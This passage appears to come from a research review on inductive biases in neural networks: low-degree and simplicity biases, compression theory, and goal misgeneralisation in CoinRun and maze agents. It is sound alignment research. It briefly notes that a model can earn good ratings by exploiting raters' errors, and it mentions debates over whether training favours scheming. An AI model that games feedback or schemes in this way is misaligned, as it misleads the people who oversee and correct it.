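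This task also distinguishes a preference for low degree from a preference for symmetry. The transformers learned something close to the minimum-degree interpolator, which singles out three positions, even though the target treats every position alike. Abbe and colleagues consider this a drawback of the low-degree bias, and suggest that a preference for symmetry or short descriptions would often suit reasoning tasks better. When they penalised the network for changing its output after a random reordering of the bits, the error fell to 0.95.

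The rule also helps explain why networks often fail on inputs longer than those in training. Suppose a string's length is its number of bits equal to $-1$. If a network trains on the parity of $k$ bits using only strings of length at most $r$, exactly one function of degree at most $r$ fits the training data. Its mean squared error over all strings exceeds $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$. For $k=3$ and $r=1$, the function is $x_1+x_2+x_3-2$, which gives $-5$ instead of $-1$ when all three bits are $-1$. In an experiment with 15 bits, a fully connected network learned less of the full parity and more of the low-degree products as the training strings got shorter.

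In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later ran several of these tasks with five seeds each. Standard transformers got all the seen parity strings right and all the unseen ones wrong. In the cyclic task, they got 4% of the unseen strings right. In a majority-vote task, the first two of three voters never both voted $-1$ during training. The transformers got 60% of the unseen strings right, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The minimum-degree interpolator has the right sign on half of those strings.

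The size of the errors suggests that the networks followed the rule less closely than these percentages imply. If the test strings cover all combinations evenly, the minimum-degree interpolator has a mean squared error of 4 on the parity task. The transformers averaged 1.41, about what a mixture of 60% minimum-degree interpolator and 40% true parity would give. Such a mixture still has the wrong sign on every unseen string.

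Ma and colleagues also overrode the bias. They added an adjustable mask to the attention mechanism, initialised to favour the interactions between bits that each task needs, and accuracy on unseen inputs rose to 99–100% on all three tasks. Masks without this information did not consistently help. Writing the same pattern into the ordinary starting weights left accuracy on unseen parity inputs at zero, because training erased the pattern. The method is not a general remedy, because designing each mask required knowing the structure of the answer, but it shows that the preference for low degree depends on the architecture.

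### The coin and the end of the level in two bits

A two-bit caricature of CoinRun illustrates what the rule implies for goals. Suppose the levels can be mirrored, so that the agent must choose between going left ($-1$) and right ($+1$). Let $c$ be the side on which the coin lies and $r$ the side on which the level ends. In training $c = r$ always, and the correct output is $c$. A function that fits can take any value $u$ at $(c,r)=(1,-1)$ and any value $v$ at $(-1,1)$. Its expansion is

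$$f = \frac{u+v}{4} + \frac{2+u-v}{4}\,c + \frac{2-u+v}{4}\,r - \frac{u+v}{4}\,cr.$$

The lowest profile has no product $cr$, so $v=-u$, which leaves $\tfrac{1+u}{2}c + \tfrac{1-u}{2}r$. An agent with $u=1$ goes for the coin, and one with $u=-1$ goes to the end of the level. The squares of the two coefficients add up to $(1+u^2)/2$, which is smallest at $u=0$. The rule therefore selects

$$f = \frac{c+r}{2},$$

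which is 0 whenever the coin and the end of the level are on opposite sides. It favours neither goal. An agent that learned exactly this function would have no preferred direction in such levels, and any small leftover from its random starting weights could tip the balance.

Zero is also the average label here, so it is the best guess an agent can make without seeing the input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often move towards the best constant guess as inputs get further from the training data. However, this tendency and the minimum-degree rule can lead to different predictions. In the parity task, the average training label is $-\tfrac13$, but the minimum-degree interpolator gives $-3$ on the withheld strings.

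The real CoinRun levels varied even less, because the coin and the end of the level were always on the right. Then $c = r = 1$ throughout training, and the minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1, meaning "go right" regardless of the coin. This matches how Koch and colleagues' agents behaved. But it is weak evidence for a bias toward low degree in particular, because a constant is the simplest function by almost any measure.

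In the mirrored version, the tie between the two goals is easy to break. Suppose the network receives $2r$ in place of $r$, so that the second input is twice as large but carries the same information. A linear model with output $w_1c + w_2(2r)$ fits the training levels whenever $w_1+2w_2=1$. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest $w_1^2+w_2^2$, namely $w_1=0.2$ and $w_2=0.4$. The learned function is then

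$$f = 0.2c + 0.8r,$$

and the agent goes to the end of the level whenever the two inputs disagree. The louder feature wins because each gradient step changes a weight in proportion to its input. The second weight grows twice as fast as the first, and the model then multiplies it by an input twice as large, so $r$ ends up with four times the influence of $c$. If the second input were three times as large, the split would be 0.1 to 0.9. As functions of the bits $c$ and $r$, nothing has changed, so the minimum-degree rule by itself gives no hint of this outcome.

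A network can also favour a feature because it is common in the training data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed a linear network trained on clusters of examples. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the network's final weight in a cluster's direction has size $\pi/(\sigma^2+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. With no variance, both get 1. The network also learns the larger cluster's direction faster. Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in experiments with ReLU networks and with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

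In the two-bit example, loudness decides between $c$ and $r$ only because they agree in every training level. A single training level in which they disagree would eventually force the linear model to put all its weight on $c$. Networks with activation functions may not shift to $c$ as completely. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) concludes that a network can favor a feature that is more available to it over one that predicts the label better. According to the paper's theory, some bias of this kind is inevitable in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but not in linear networks. Brown and Young's maze experiments measured the corresponding property, salience, in agents.

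Changing the form of the inputs can matter even more than changing their scale. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on one period of a sine wave, from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. One received $x$ and the other $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. Both had an error of 0.3% on the training interval. On the next period, the network that received $x$ had an error of 155.9%, while the other stayed at 0.3%. The same change of inputs reduced the error of a pretrained model with frozen weights from 226.2% to 0.1%. As with Rahaman and colleagues' flower-shaped curve, the effect of the bias depends on which inputs the network receives.

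### Where the rule weakens

Other architectures follow the rule less closely than transformers do. Abbe and colleagues tested a fully connected network with four hidden layers and a very wide two-layer network, the latter scaled so that its hidden units could learn. Both kept a noticeable share of the high-degree products. In the deeper network, larger learning rates increased that share, but it stayed below one half at every rate where training worked.

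The rule also needs enough irrelevant bits. When the target was the product of four bits, one of them frozen, a transformer almost recovered the true product if the input had no other bits. As Abbe and colleagues added irrelevant bits, it soon switched to the product of the three bits that varied. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports a counterexample to the rule, in which transformers trained on the logical AND of all their input bits did not learn the minimum-degree interpolator. It conjectures that transformers learn the shortest fitting program in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations are easy for a transformer to carry out. Abbe and colleagues consider the AND task a boundary case because it has no irrelevant bits. A goal may well depend on only a few features of a scene, which would favour the rule, but nobody knows how to count the relevant and irrelevant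 "bits" in an image.

Causal attention, which most language models use, can be another exception. It lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, whereas the transformers in the main experiments let every position draw on every other. Abbe and colleagues trained causal transformers on the product of two bits out of 16, with one of the two frozen, in eight arrangements. Without explicit information about position, the leak was 0.55 when the two bits came first in the string and the first was frozen, and 0.47 when they came last and the last was frozen. In the other six arrangements it was at most 0.15. With explicit information about position, which language models usually have in some form, the largest leak was 0.17.

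*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards low sensitivity, and derives from this bias that some functions should be effectively unlearnable. But trained transformers learned one of these functions, FIRST, at practical input lengths.

The rule is least reliable when inputs can take more than two values. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) proves that random features models still approach the lowest-degree solution if their random weights are very small, or if the inputs are suitable complex numbers. With ordinary random weights, they often do not. In one example, where the target was the constant 1 and $x_1$ was always 1 in training, a model with the activation function $(1+z)^2$ learned $\tfrac35 + \tfrac25x_1$ instead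 of the constant.

Pushkin and colleagues also gave transformers the product task with inputs from $\{-1,0,1\}$. The target was $x_1x_2$, and at least one of the two inputs was 1 in every training example. The minimum-degree interpolator is $x_1+x_2-1$, as before. At a moderate learning rate, the transformers instead learned a function very close to

$$\tfrac12\left[(1+x_1)(1+x_2)+(1-x_1^2)(1-x_2^2)\right]-1.$$

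The coefficients had not settled after six million steps at the much lower rate that had produced the minimum-degree interpolator for bits, but they did not seem to be approaching $x_1+x_2-1$. The function above is complicated by degree, since it has degree 4 as a polynomial, but it can be stated in a few words. It equals the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at each of the nine combinations of $-1$, 0 and 1, and taking a minimum is one of the basic operations in RASP-L.

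## The case that the simplest compatible goal wins

Finding the smaller of two numbers is complicated to express as a polynomial but takes only a short instruction, so a network that learns to do it may prefer simple functions even if it doesn't prefer low-degree polynomials. People who expect a network to learn the simplest compatible goal mean simplest in some broader sense like this. In CoinRun, for example, "move right" takes less to specify than "go to the coin", which requires recognising coins and steering towards them.

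The usual argument for the view rests on the conjecture that a simple goal should constrain fewer of a network's weights than a complicated one, leaving more of them free. If a network has only three weights, the networks that pursue a goal fixing one weight form a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible weights, while those that pursue a goal fixing two form a line. A search that starts at a random point is more likely to run into the surface than the line. If the weights lie between 0 and 1, and a fixed weight has to be within 0.01 of its target, each fixed weight cuts the share of suitable networks by a factor of 50. A goal that fixes ten more weights than its rival then has a share about $10^{17}$ times smaller.

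Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, so this argument makes the view plausible but does not prove it. It also assumes that simple goals come with simple rules for choosing actions, since the weights encode the rules.

Simplicity could also favour the intended goal. Human feedback contains errors, and a model can earn good ratings by exploiting them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hope that feedback is close enough to human values for the intended behaviour to be the simplest fit to it, since a model that also reproduced the raters' errors would have to learn something extra. In support, the paper cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its mistakes without seeing the right answers. A simplicity bias therefore helps if the intended goal is simpler than its rivals, which it probably isn't in CoinRun.

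### Simple rules before complex ones

The tree-chopping agent of Shah and colleagues first learned a simple rule, to chop trees, and later a more complex one, to chop trees if at least seven were standing. While the agent was still acting almost at random, its world, Tree Gridworld, usually contained ten trees. The experimenters measured the agent's "affinity" for trees at each number of trees remaining, on a scale where 0 roughly matches random movement and 1 roughly matches always going for a tree. Around the first peak in reward, the agent had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three were left. Much later, its affinity was near zero with six trees or fewer and rose sharply at seven, and the world usually held six to nine trees.

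Reward alone could explain this sequence, because chopping faster increased reward early on but not later. The 256 copies of the world that ran at once do not count as 256 repetitions, because they all trained the same agent. In a variant where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still felled every tree, so it could never recover from following the simple rule.

Shah and colleagues' experiment with apples and shields fits a strict version of the view less well. The agents' behavior fell between the simpler rule, "collect apples and shields", and the more complex one, "collect shields while there are monsters, and otherwise apples".

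Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a theoretical reason to expect simple rules first. They study an idealised learner that keeps a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. Around any solution, they measure complexity by the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which describes how quickly the volume of nearly-as-good weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly as good" tightens. In the three-weight picture, each fixed weight typically adds ½ to $\lambda$. They prove that after $n$ episodes, the learner concentrates on the region of weights where

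$$nG + \lambda \log n$$

is smallest, apart from some lesser terms. Here $G$ is the regret, the amount by which the average reward falls short of the best possible. The first term grows faster than the second, so an agent can begin with a simple rule that has high regret and later move to a complex one with low regret.

They then checked whether ordinary gradient descent behaves this way. In a small gridworld, an agent searched for cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell and the estimated $\lambda$ rose, both sharply. As in Tree Gridworld, each switch to a more complex rule also brought more reward,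 so the experiment supports the predicted trade-off but does not test which of two equally rewarded rules the agent would learn.

### Measures of simplicity

The best-known measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A function that takes seven bits and returns one has 128 possible inputs, so its outputs, written in a fixed order, form a 128-bit string. If the function always returns 0, a very short program can print the string. For most strings, no program is much shorter than the string itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers usually substitute a Lempel–Ziv measure, based on a compression method that builds a dictionary of the patterns in a string. A string with many repeated patterns needs only a small dictionary.

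Simplicity measured by program length can differ greatly from smoothness. A very short program can compute parity by counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd, but parity is a high-frequency function, and networks generalise poorly on it. The length of the shortest program therefore cannot by itself predict what networks learn.

A second measure is based on the network's own parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. A function is simple by this measure if it takes up a large share of parameter space, or equivalently if it has a high probability $P(f)$ under randomly drawn weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated these probabilities for a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU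 units. This network can compute almost all of the $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions.

If all functions were equally likely, ten billion random settings of the weights would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The probability of the $r$-th most common function was close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

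so the most common one had a probability of about 1%. If the same law holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing how they drew the random weights made very little difference.

All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a general result about maps from inputs to outputs,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

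where $\tilde K(f)$ is an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. The result does not prove that a map has a bias, and since it is only an upper bound, a particular simple function can still be rare. The probability of a function also went down with the length of the shortest Boolean expression for it and with its sensitivity to changes in the input. These measures agreed broadly but differed in the regularities they could detect.

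To get from random weights to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data. The probability that training produces a particular function $f$ that fits the data is then roughly proportional to $P(f)$. They could not easily vary the strength of the bias to test whether it caused the networks to generalise well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found a way to do this using networks with tanh units, in which the bias weakens as the standard deviation of the random starting weights increases.

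Counting functions shows how strong the bias needs to be. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. With a slightly weaker bias, say $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 20 ($2^{0.1 \times 100} \approx 1{,}000$).

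Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any given training set, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple target functions, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 did well, and those with a standard deviation of 8 did much worse. Even the second group had a strong bias toward simple functions, with the simplest about $10^{25}$ times as likely as an average function. Both groups did badly on very complex targets.

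When Mingard and colleagues trained the strongly biased networks from 1,000 random starting points, the function the networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target. This bears directly on goals because networks that learned a simpler function still fitted every training example, and were wrong only on inputs outside the training set.

The random-draw assumption also predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found. Mingard and colleagues made this prediction by multiplying each function's probability under random weights by the chance that it fits $m$ random training examples, which is about $(1-\epsilon)^m$ for a function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs. When two functions both fit the whole training set, only their probabilities under random weights matter. If these fall as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is a function's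 complexity in bits, a function that is ten bits simpler is about a thousand times as likely to be learned.

This is the best experimental support for the second view in small networks, but it does not cover situations in which different goals lead to different behavior. Mingard and colleagues chose the test inputs at random, so these were of the same kind as the training inputs, whereas the agent never saw the coin in a new place during training. They found similar patterns with handwritten digits and small photographs, but could not calculate predictions for networks of that size. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases of the training algorithm beyond the bias in random weights.

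The third measure, description length, is the number of bits needed to specify a model under a given code, and it is closely linked to the second. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) treats a neighbourhood of similarly good networks as a single model. If the distribution of the random starting weights is already known, a large neighbourhood takes fewer bits to specify than a small one. A neighbourhood with a probability of 1/1,024, for example, takes ten bits. The number of bits also rises with the size of the weights, which matters for explanations of grokking.

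Any prediction about goals depends on which measure of simplicity applies, and so do the arguments over whether training favours scheming. "Reach the coin" is short in English, but may take many bits to represent in a network that has no feature for coins.

### When a simple feature displaces a better one

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) showed experimentally how strong the preference for simple features can be. It defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that feature alone. For the simplest feature, one threshold separated the two classes. For a more complex one, the classes alternated in five bands, so the boundary needed four pieces.

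Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling all the five-band features among the test examples did not change how the networks ranked the examples, while shuffling the simple feature reduced the ranking to chance. The result was the same with 249 five-band features. When the simple feature was absent, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the five-band features, so they were able to learn them.

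In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a photograph of a car or truck below it, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Networks could rely on a simple feature even when it was less predictive than complex ones. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of several seven-band features allowed 100%. Networks of six sizes ignored the complex features and reached only about 95% on test data. They got between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples right, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions to the simple rule. Description length does not easily explain this result. With enough data, listing those exceptions takes more bits than stating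 a complex rule that has none, so a learner that minimised total description length would eventually switch to a complex feature.

Harshay Shah and colleagues also proved that, on a simplified dataset, a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns to rely on the simple feature, even if that feature separates the classes by a much smaller gap than the complex one does. The loudness of a feature, which decided the two-bit CoinRun example, therefore cannot explain this result.

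These datasets were artificial, with features that differed greatly in complexity. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) extended the finding somewhat in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, which studied two-layer networks that start with very small weights. They proved that early in training, the units that affect the classification line up in a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of units. When they trained a larger image network on pairs of digits and photographs, it relied more heavily on the digits, the shortcut in this experiment, towards the end of training.

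### The architecture sets the preferred complexity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that each neural network architecture favours a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. They gave networks random weights, recorded their outputs on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting function by its frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it and its Lempel–Ziv complexity. The three measures agreed closely.

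Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply as depth or weight size increased. Multiplying internal signals with one another also raised complexity. Two common components lowered it. These were layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, and residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer. The number of units per layer had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency. Its random functions looked like white noise, and it was useless in practice because it did not generalise.

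These differences persisted after training. In one task, the inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the faster the label alternates as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training examples in all three versions but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised in all three versions once the experimenters tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each activation function. Faster alternation required a larger constant.

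The same constant could change which of two rules a network learned when both fit the training data. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of digits next to a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour indicated the correct output. With a small constant, which favours low complexity, the networks learned to use the colour more easily. With a medium constant they used the digit more, and with a large one they got worse at using the digit again. A rule's complexity therefore has to match what the architecture favours, so the simplest compatible rule wins only if the architecture favours low complexity.

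Most current architectures are probably biased towards simplicity. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences with an untrained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, giving it new random weights each time. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's activation function with ReLU made them more compressible, while tanh or sine made them less compressible. Attention multiplies signals, which pushes towards complexity, while layer normalisation and residual connections push towards simplicity.

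*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* extended this work in 2025 by learning the activation function itself. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on validation data. For ordinary image classification, the learned function closely resembled GELU. For many tables that mixed data types, such as dates and categories, more complex functions worked better.

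The 2025 experiments also included images that combined a digit with a photograph, with ten classes. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy on photographs alone was 10%, no better than chance. One learned activation function made the network rely more on the photograph, and another made it rely more on the digit. But networks steered towards the photographs never became as good at classifying them as networks trained on unambiguous photographs, and with enough training they went back to relying mainly on simple features. The outer loop also used information that an ambiguous training set lacks, because only the desired feature predicted the label in its validation data.

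### A trade-off between complexity and fit

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the second view into a numerical prediction. They compare learning to sending someone the labels of $N$ training examples in as few bits as possible, when the receiver already has the inputs. The sender first describes a model and then encodes the labels with its help. A model that assigns a probability of ½ to the correct label leaves one bit to send for that example, and one that assigns a probability of 1 leaves none. Apart from a part that is the same for all models, the expected total for a model $p$ is

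$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits in the model's description and $D(p)$ is the average number of excess bits per example, compared with a model that knows the true probabilities. The theory is that a network learns whichever model has the lowest total.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has 0.3 excess bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and has no excess. The totals are equal when

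$$100 + 0.3N = 1{,}000, \qquad N = 3{,}000.$$

With fewer than 3,000 examples, the shortcut has the lower total, so the network should learn it and switch to the intended rule only when there are more. If the excess were only 0.15 bits, the switch would come at 6,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether a digit was at least 5. The images were split into two environments. Low digits were usually green and high digits red in the first, and the colours were reversed in the second. Some versions also had a watermark in the last column of pixels, taken from a set of patterns specific to the image's environment. Colour was a simple feature, the digit's shape was more complex, and the watermark was complex because a network could use it only by memorising the patterns.

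In the first setting, three quarters of the images came from one environment, there were no watermarks, and the digit always determined the label. A network using only colour could be right 75% of the time, leaving about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while one that identified every digit correctly would leave none. As the theory predicts, networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on many.

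In the second setting, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The experimenters also flipped 15% of the labels at random and then coloured the images according to the flipped labels. A network that read every digit correctly could therefore reach only 85% accuracy, which leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. A network that memorised all 100 watermarks could identify the environment and then infer the label exactly from the colour. The networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they increasingly used the watermark and colour, a strategy that would fail in any environment with new watermarks.

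Below some amount of data, networks thus learn a shortcut that is too simple. Sometimes there is also an upper limit, beyond which more data makes them worse in new environments. The upper limit exists only if some complex rule fits the training data better than the intended one. If feedback is correct and the intended goal always earns the most reward, no other goal can fit better. But if the feedback contains predictable errors, a model of the raters that includes their errors fits better than the intended goal. The hope described in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* would then hold only up to some amount of feedback.

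To make their predictions, Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's description length. For each feature, they shuffled all the other features in the training data, trained new networks on larger and larger datasets, and recorded how well each network predicted the next batch of examples. The description length is the total number of excess bits on these predictions until the feature is learned completely, so a feature counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples.

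The experiments varied how well the features predicted the label and how many watermarks there were. A network counted as having switched features when shuffling one feature began to reduce its accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across configurations, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks switched, and the sizes themselves were also close. Making colour less predictive led networks to switch to digits at smaller dataset sizes, and adding watermarks led them to switch away from digits at larger ones. The networks shifted gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change.

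This is an impressive fit, but for a narrow case. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because the method requires training many of them. The theory also assumes that each candidate model uses separate features, but real tasks often have many features that each partly predict the label. The measure of simplicity comes from the learning curves of the same kind of network, so the theory gives no way to tell from the wording of two goals which one is simpler. It predicts what a network will learn from several features together, given how quickly the network learns each one alone.

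*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks learn simpler mappings faster, and that training a series of networks, each on the outputs of the one before, strengthens the preference for simple mappings. Prior training can change what counts as simple. For example, if a pretrained network already has a feature for coins, a goal that involves coins takes fewer additional bits to specify. Marty and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, pretraining may make complex solutions available with less data.

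### Goals that agree on all the training data

In the earlier example, the network switches at 3,000 examples because the shortcut has 0.3 excess bits per example. The excess comes from examples in which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. If the two agree on every training example, the excess is zero for both, and the totals are

$$100 \quad\text{and}\quad 1{,}000$$

for any value of $N$. The simpler rule is 900 bits cheaper after a hundred examples and still 900 bits cheaper after a hundred million. No amount of such data causes a switch. In CoinRun, a million more levels with the coin at the end would not have favoured the coin.

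The formula of Elliott and colleagues leads to an even stronger conclusion, that when two goals have the same regret, more data makes the idealised learner favour the simpler one more strongly. The terms $nG$ cancel, and the formula's values for the two goals differ by $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log n$. The odds in favour of the simpler goal therefore grow in proportion to $n^{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$. If the two values of $\lambda$ differ by 1, ten times as many episodes make the odds ten times as high.

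A few examples that distinguish the goals can have a large effect. Suppose the two rules disagree on 2% of the examples, and the shortcut has 5 excess bits on each. The average excess is 0.1 bits, so the switch comes at 9,000 examples, of which 180 distinguish the rules. If the rules disagree on only 0.2%, the switch comes at 90,000 examples, of which 180 again distinguish them. In the compression theory, then, the switch depends on the number of distinguishing examples rather than their share. Actual training may be less sensitive to a few such examples, since in the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues the share matters, however many levels there are in total.

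Testing a network on examples similar to its training examples does not solve the problem either. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) concludes from such ambiguity that standard tests cannot give enough assurance that a widely used system is safe. It calls for a mathematical account of how the structure of the data shapes the structure inside a network.

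## The case that salience and training history decide

Marty and colleagues counted a feature as simple if a network learns it from few examples, which nearly abandons a general measure of simplicity. The third view abandons it entirely. On this view, a network's goal depends on what the network learned before and on salience, meaning how readily that particular network picks up each feature. Whether colour or shape prevails can therefore vary between networks, and two agents that finish training on the same task can have different goals because their earlier training differed.

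### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Koch and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested them in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably went to the gem. Going to yellow things and going to lines had earned the same reward in training, so the agents seemed to favour colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause. They noticed that the comparison was slightly unfair because the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The two objects were also slightly different shades of yellow. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one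 object without crossing the other. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most of them stayed competent in the test mazes. Trained agents took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. To calibrate the preferences, the experimenters made one object invisible and found that agents still stepped on it about 20% of the time on their way to the line. They therefore treated choosing an object in 80% of the mazes as a full preference for it.

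Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, although several had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. So changing the seed alone could change what a competent agent pursued.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the way computers encode colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red grid or the green grid alone. An agent that relies on the red grid can easily miss a green line and goes to the gem, while one that relies on the green grid can see both objects. Either grid is enough to earn the reward, so which one an agent comes to rely on is arbitrary.

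The background textures complicated this, because they were not equally bright in the three colours. With plain black backgrounds and 100 new agents, the tests with red and green lines gave much more similar results. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If only the colour grids mattered, an agent that preferred the green line to the red one should also have preferred the yellow gem to the red line, because yellow contains green. Agents tended to do this, but one preference explained only 56% of the variation in the other. Agent-8894 (named after its seed) preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

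A last group of 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and then faced 11 different pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single primary colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found other kinds of outlier too, each in about one in 500 agents. They worry that a large model could be such an outlier, and no developer can afford to train it hundreds of times to find out. They also concede that their mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn any meaningful generalisation.

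Differences between seeds are consistent with the view that networks learn the simplest goal. A detector for the red grid is about as simple as a detector for the green grid, so even if training always favored the simplest goal, chance could decide between the two. But in such cases, any theory can predict at most the odds of each outcome.

### Agents with two goals in succession

Brown and Young deliberately varied the training history. Their agents had to reach an object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring) in an 8 × 8 maze, which makes 12 possible goals. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps. An agent trained on a red cross could do equally well by pursuing red things or crosses.

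They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal, which gave 96 agents with a two-stage history. Another 190 agents had one or two stages in which some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. Each of the 298 agents then faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The 24 objects included green ones and two shapes that had never been part of a goal.

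Training did not require the agents to behave consistently in these tests. An agent could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To check, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, like a chess rating. The difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent will choose one over the other. They fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the remaining quarter. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of those pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, even over objects they had never seen in training.

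The agents' preferences followed shape more than colour, but this depended on the specific shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The cross was the most salient feature overall and black the least. The maze walls were also black, and agents trained on black goals generalised by shape.

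Values from the first stage often survived the second. One agent learned first to reach a blue diamond and then, in the second stage, a red cross. It ended up valuing crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had never rewarded it for reaching either. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

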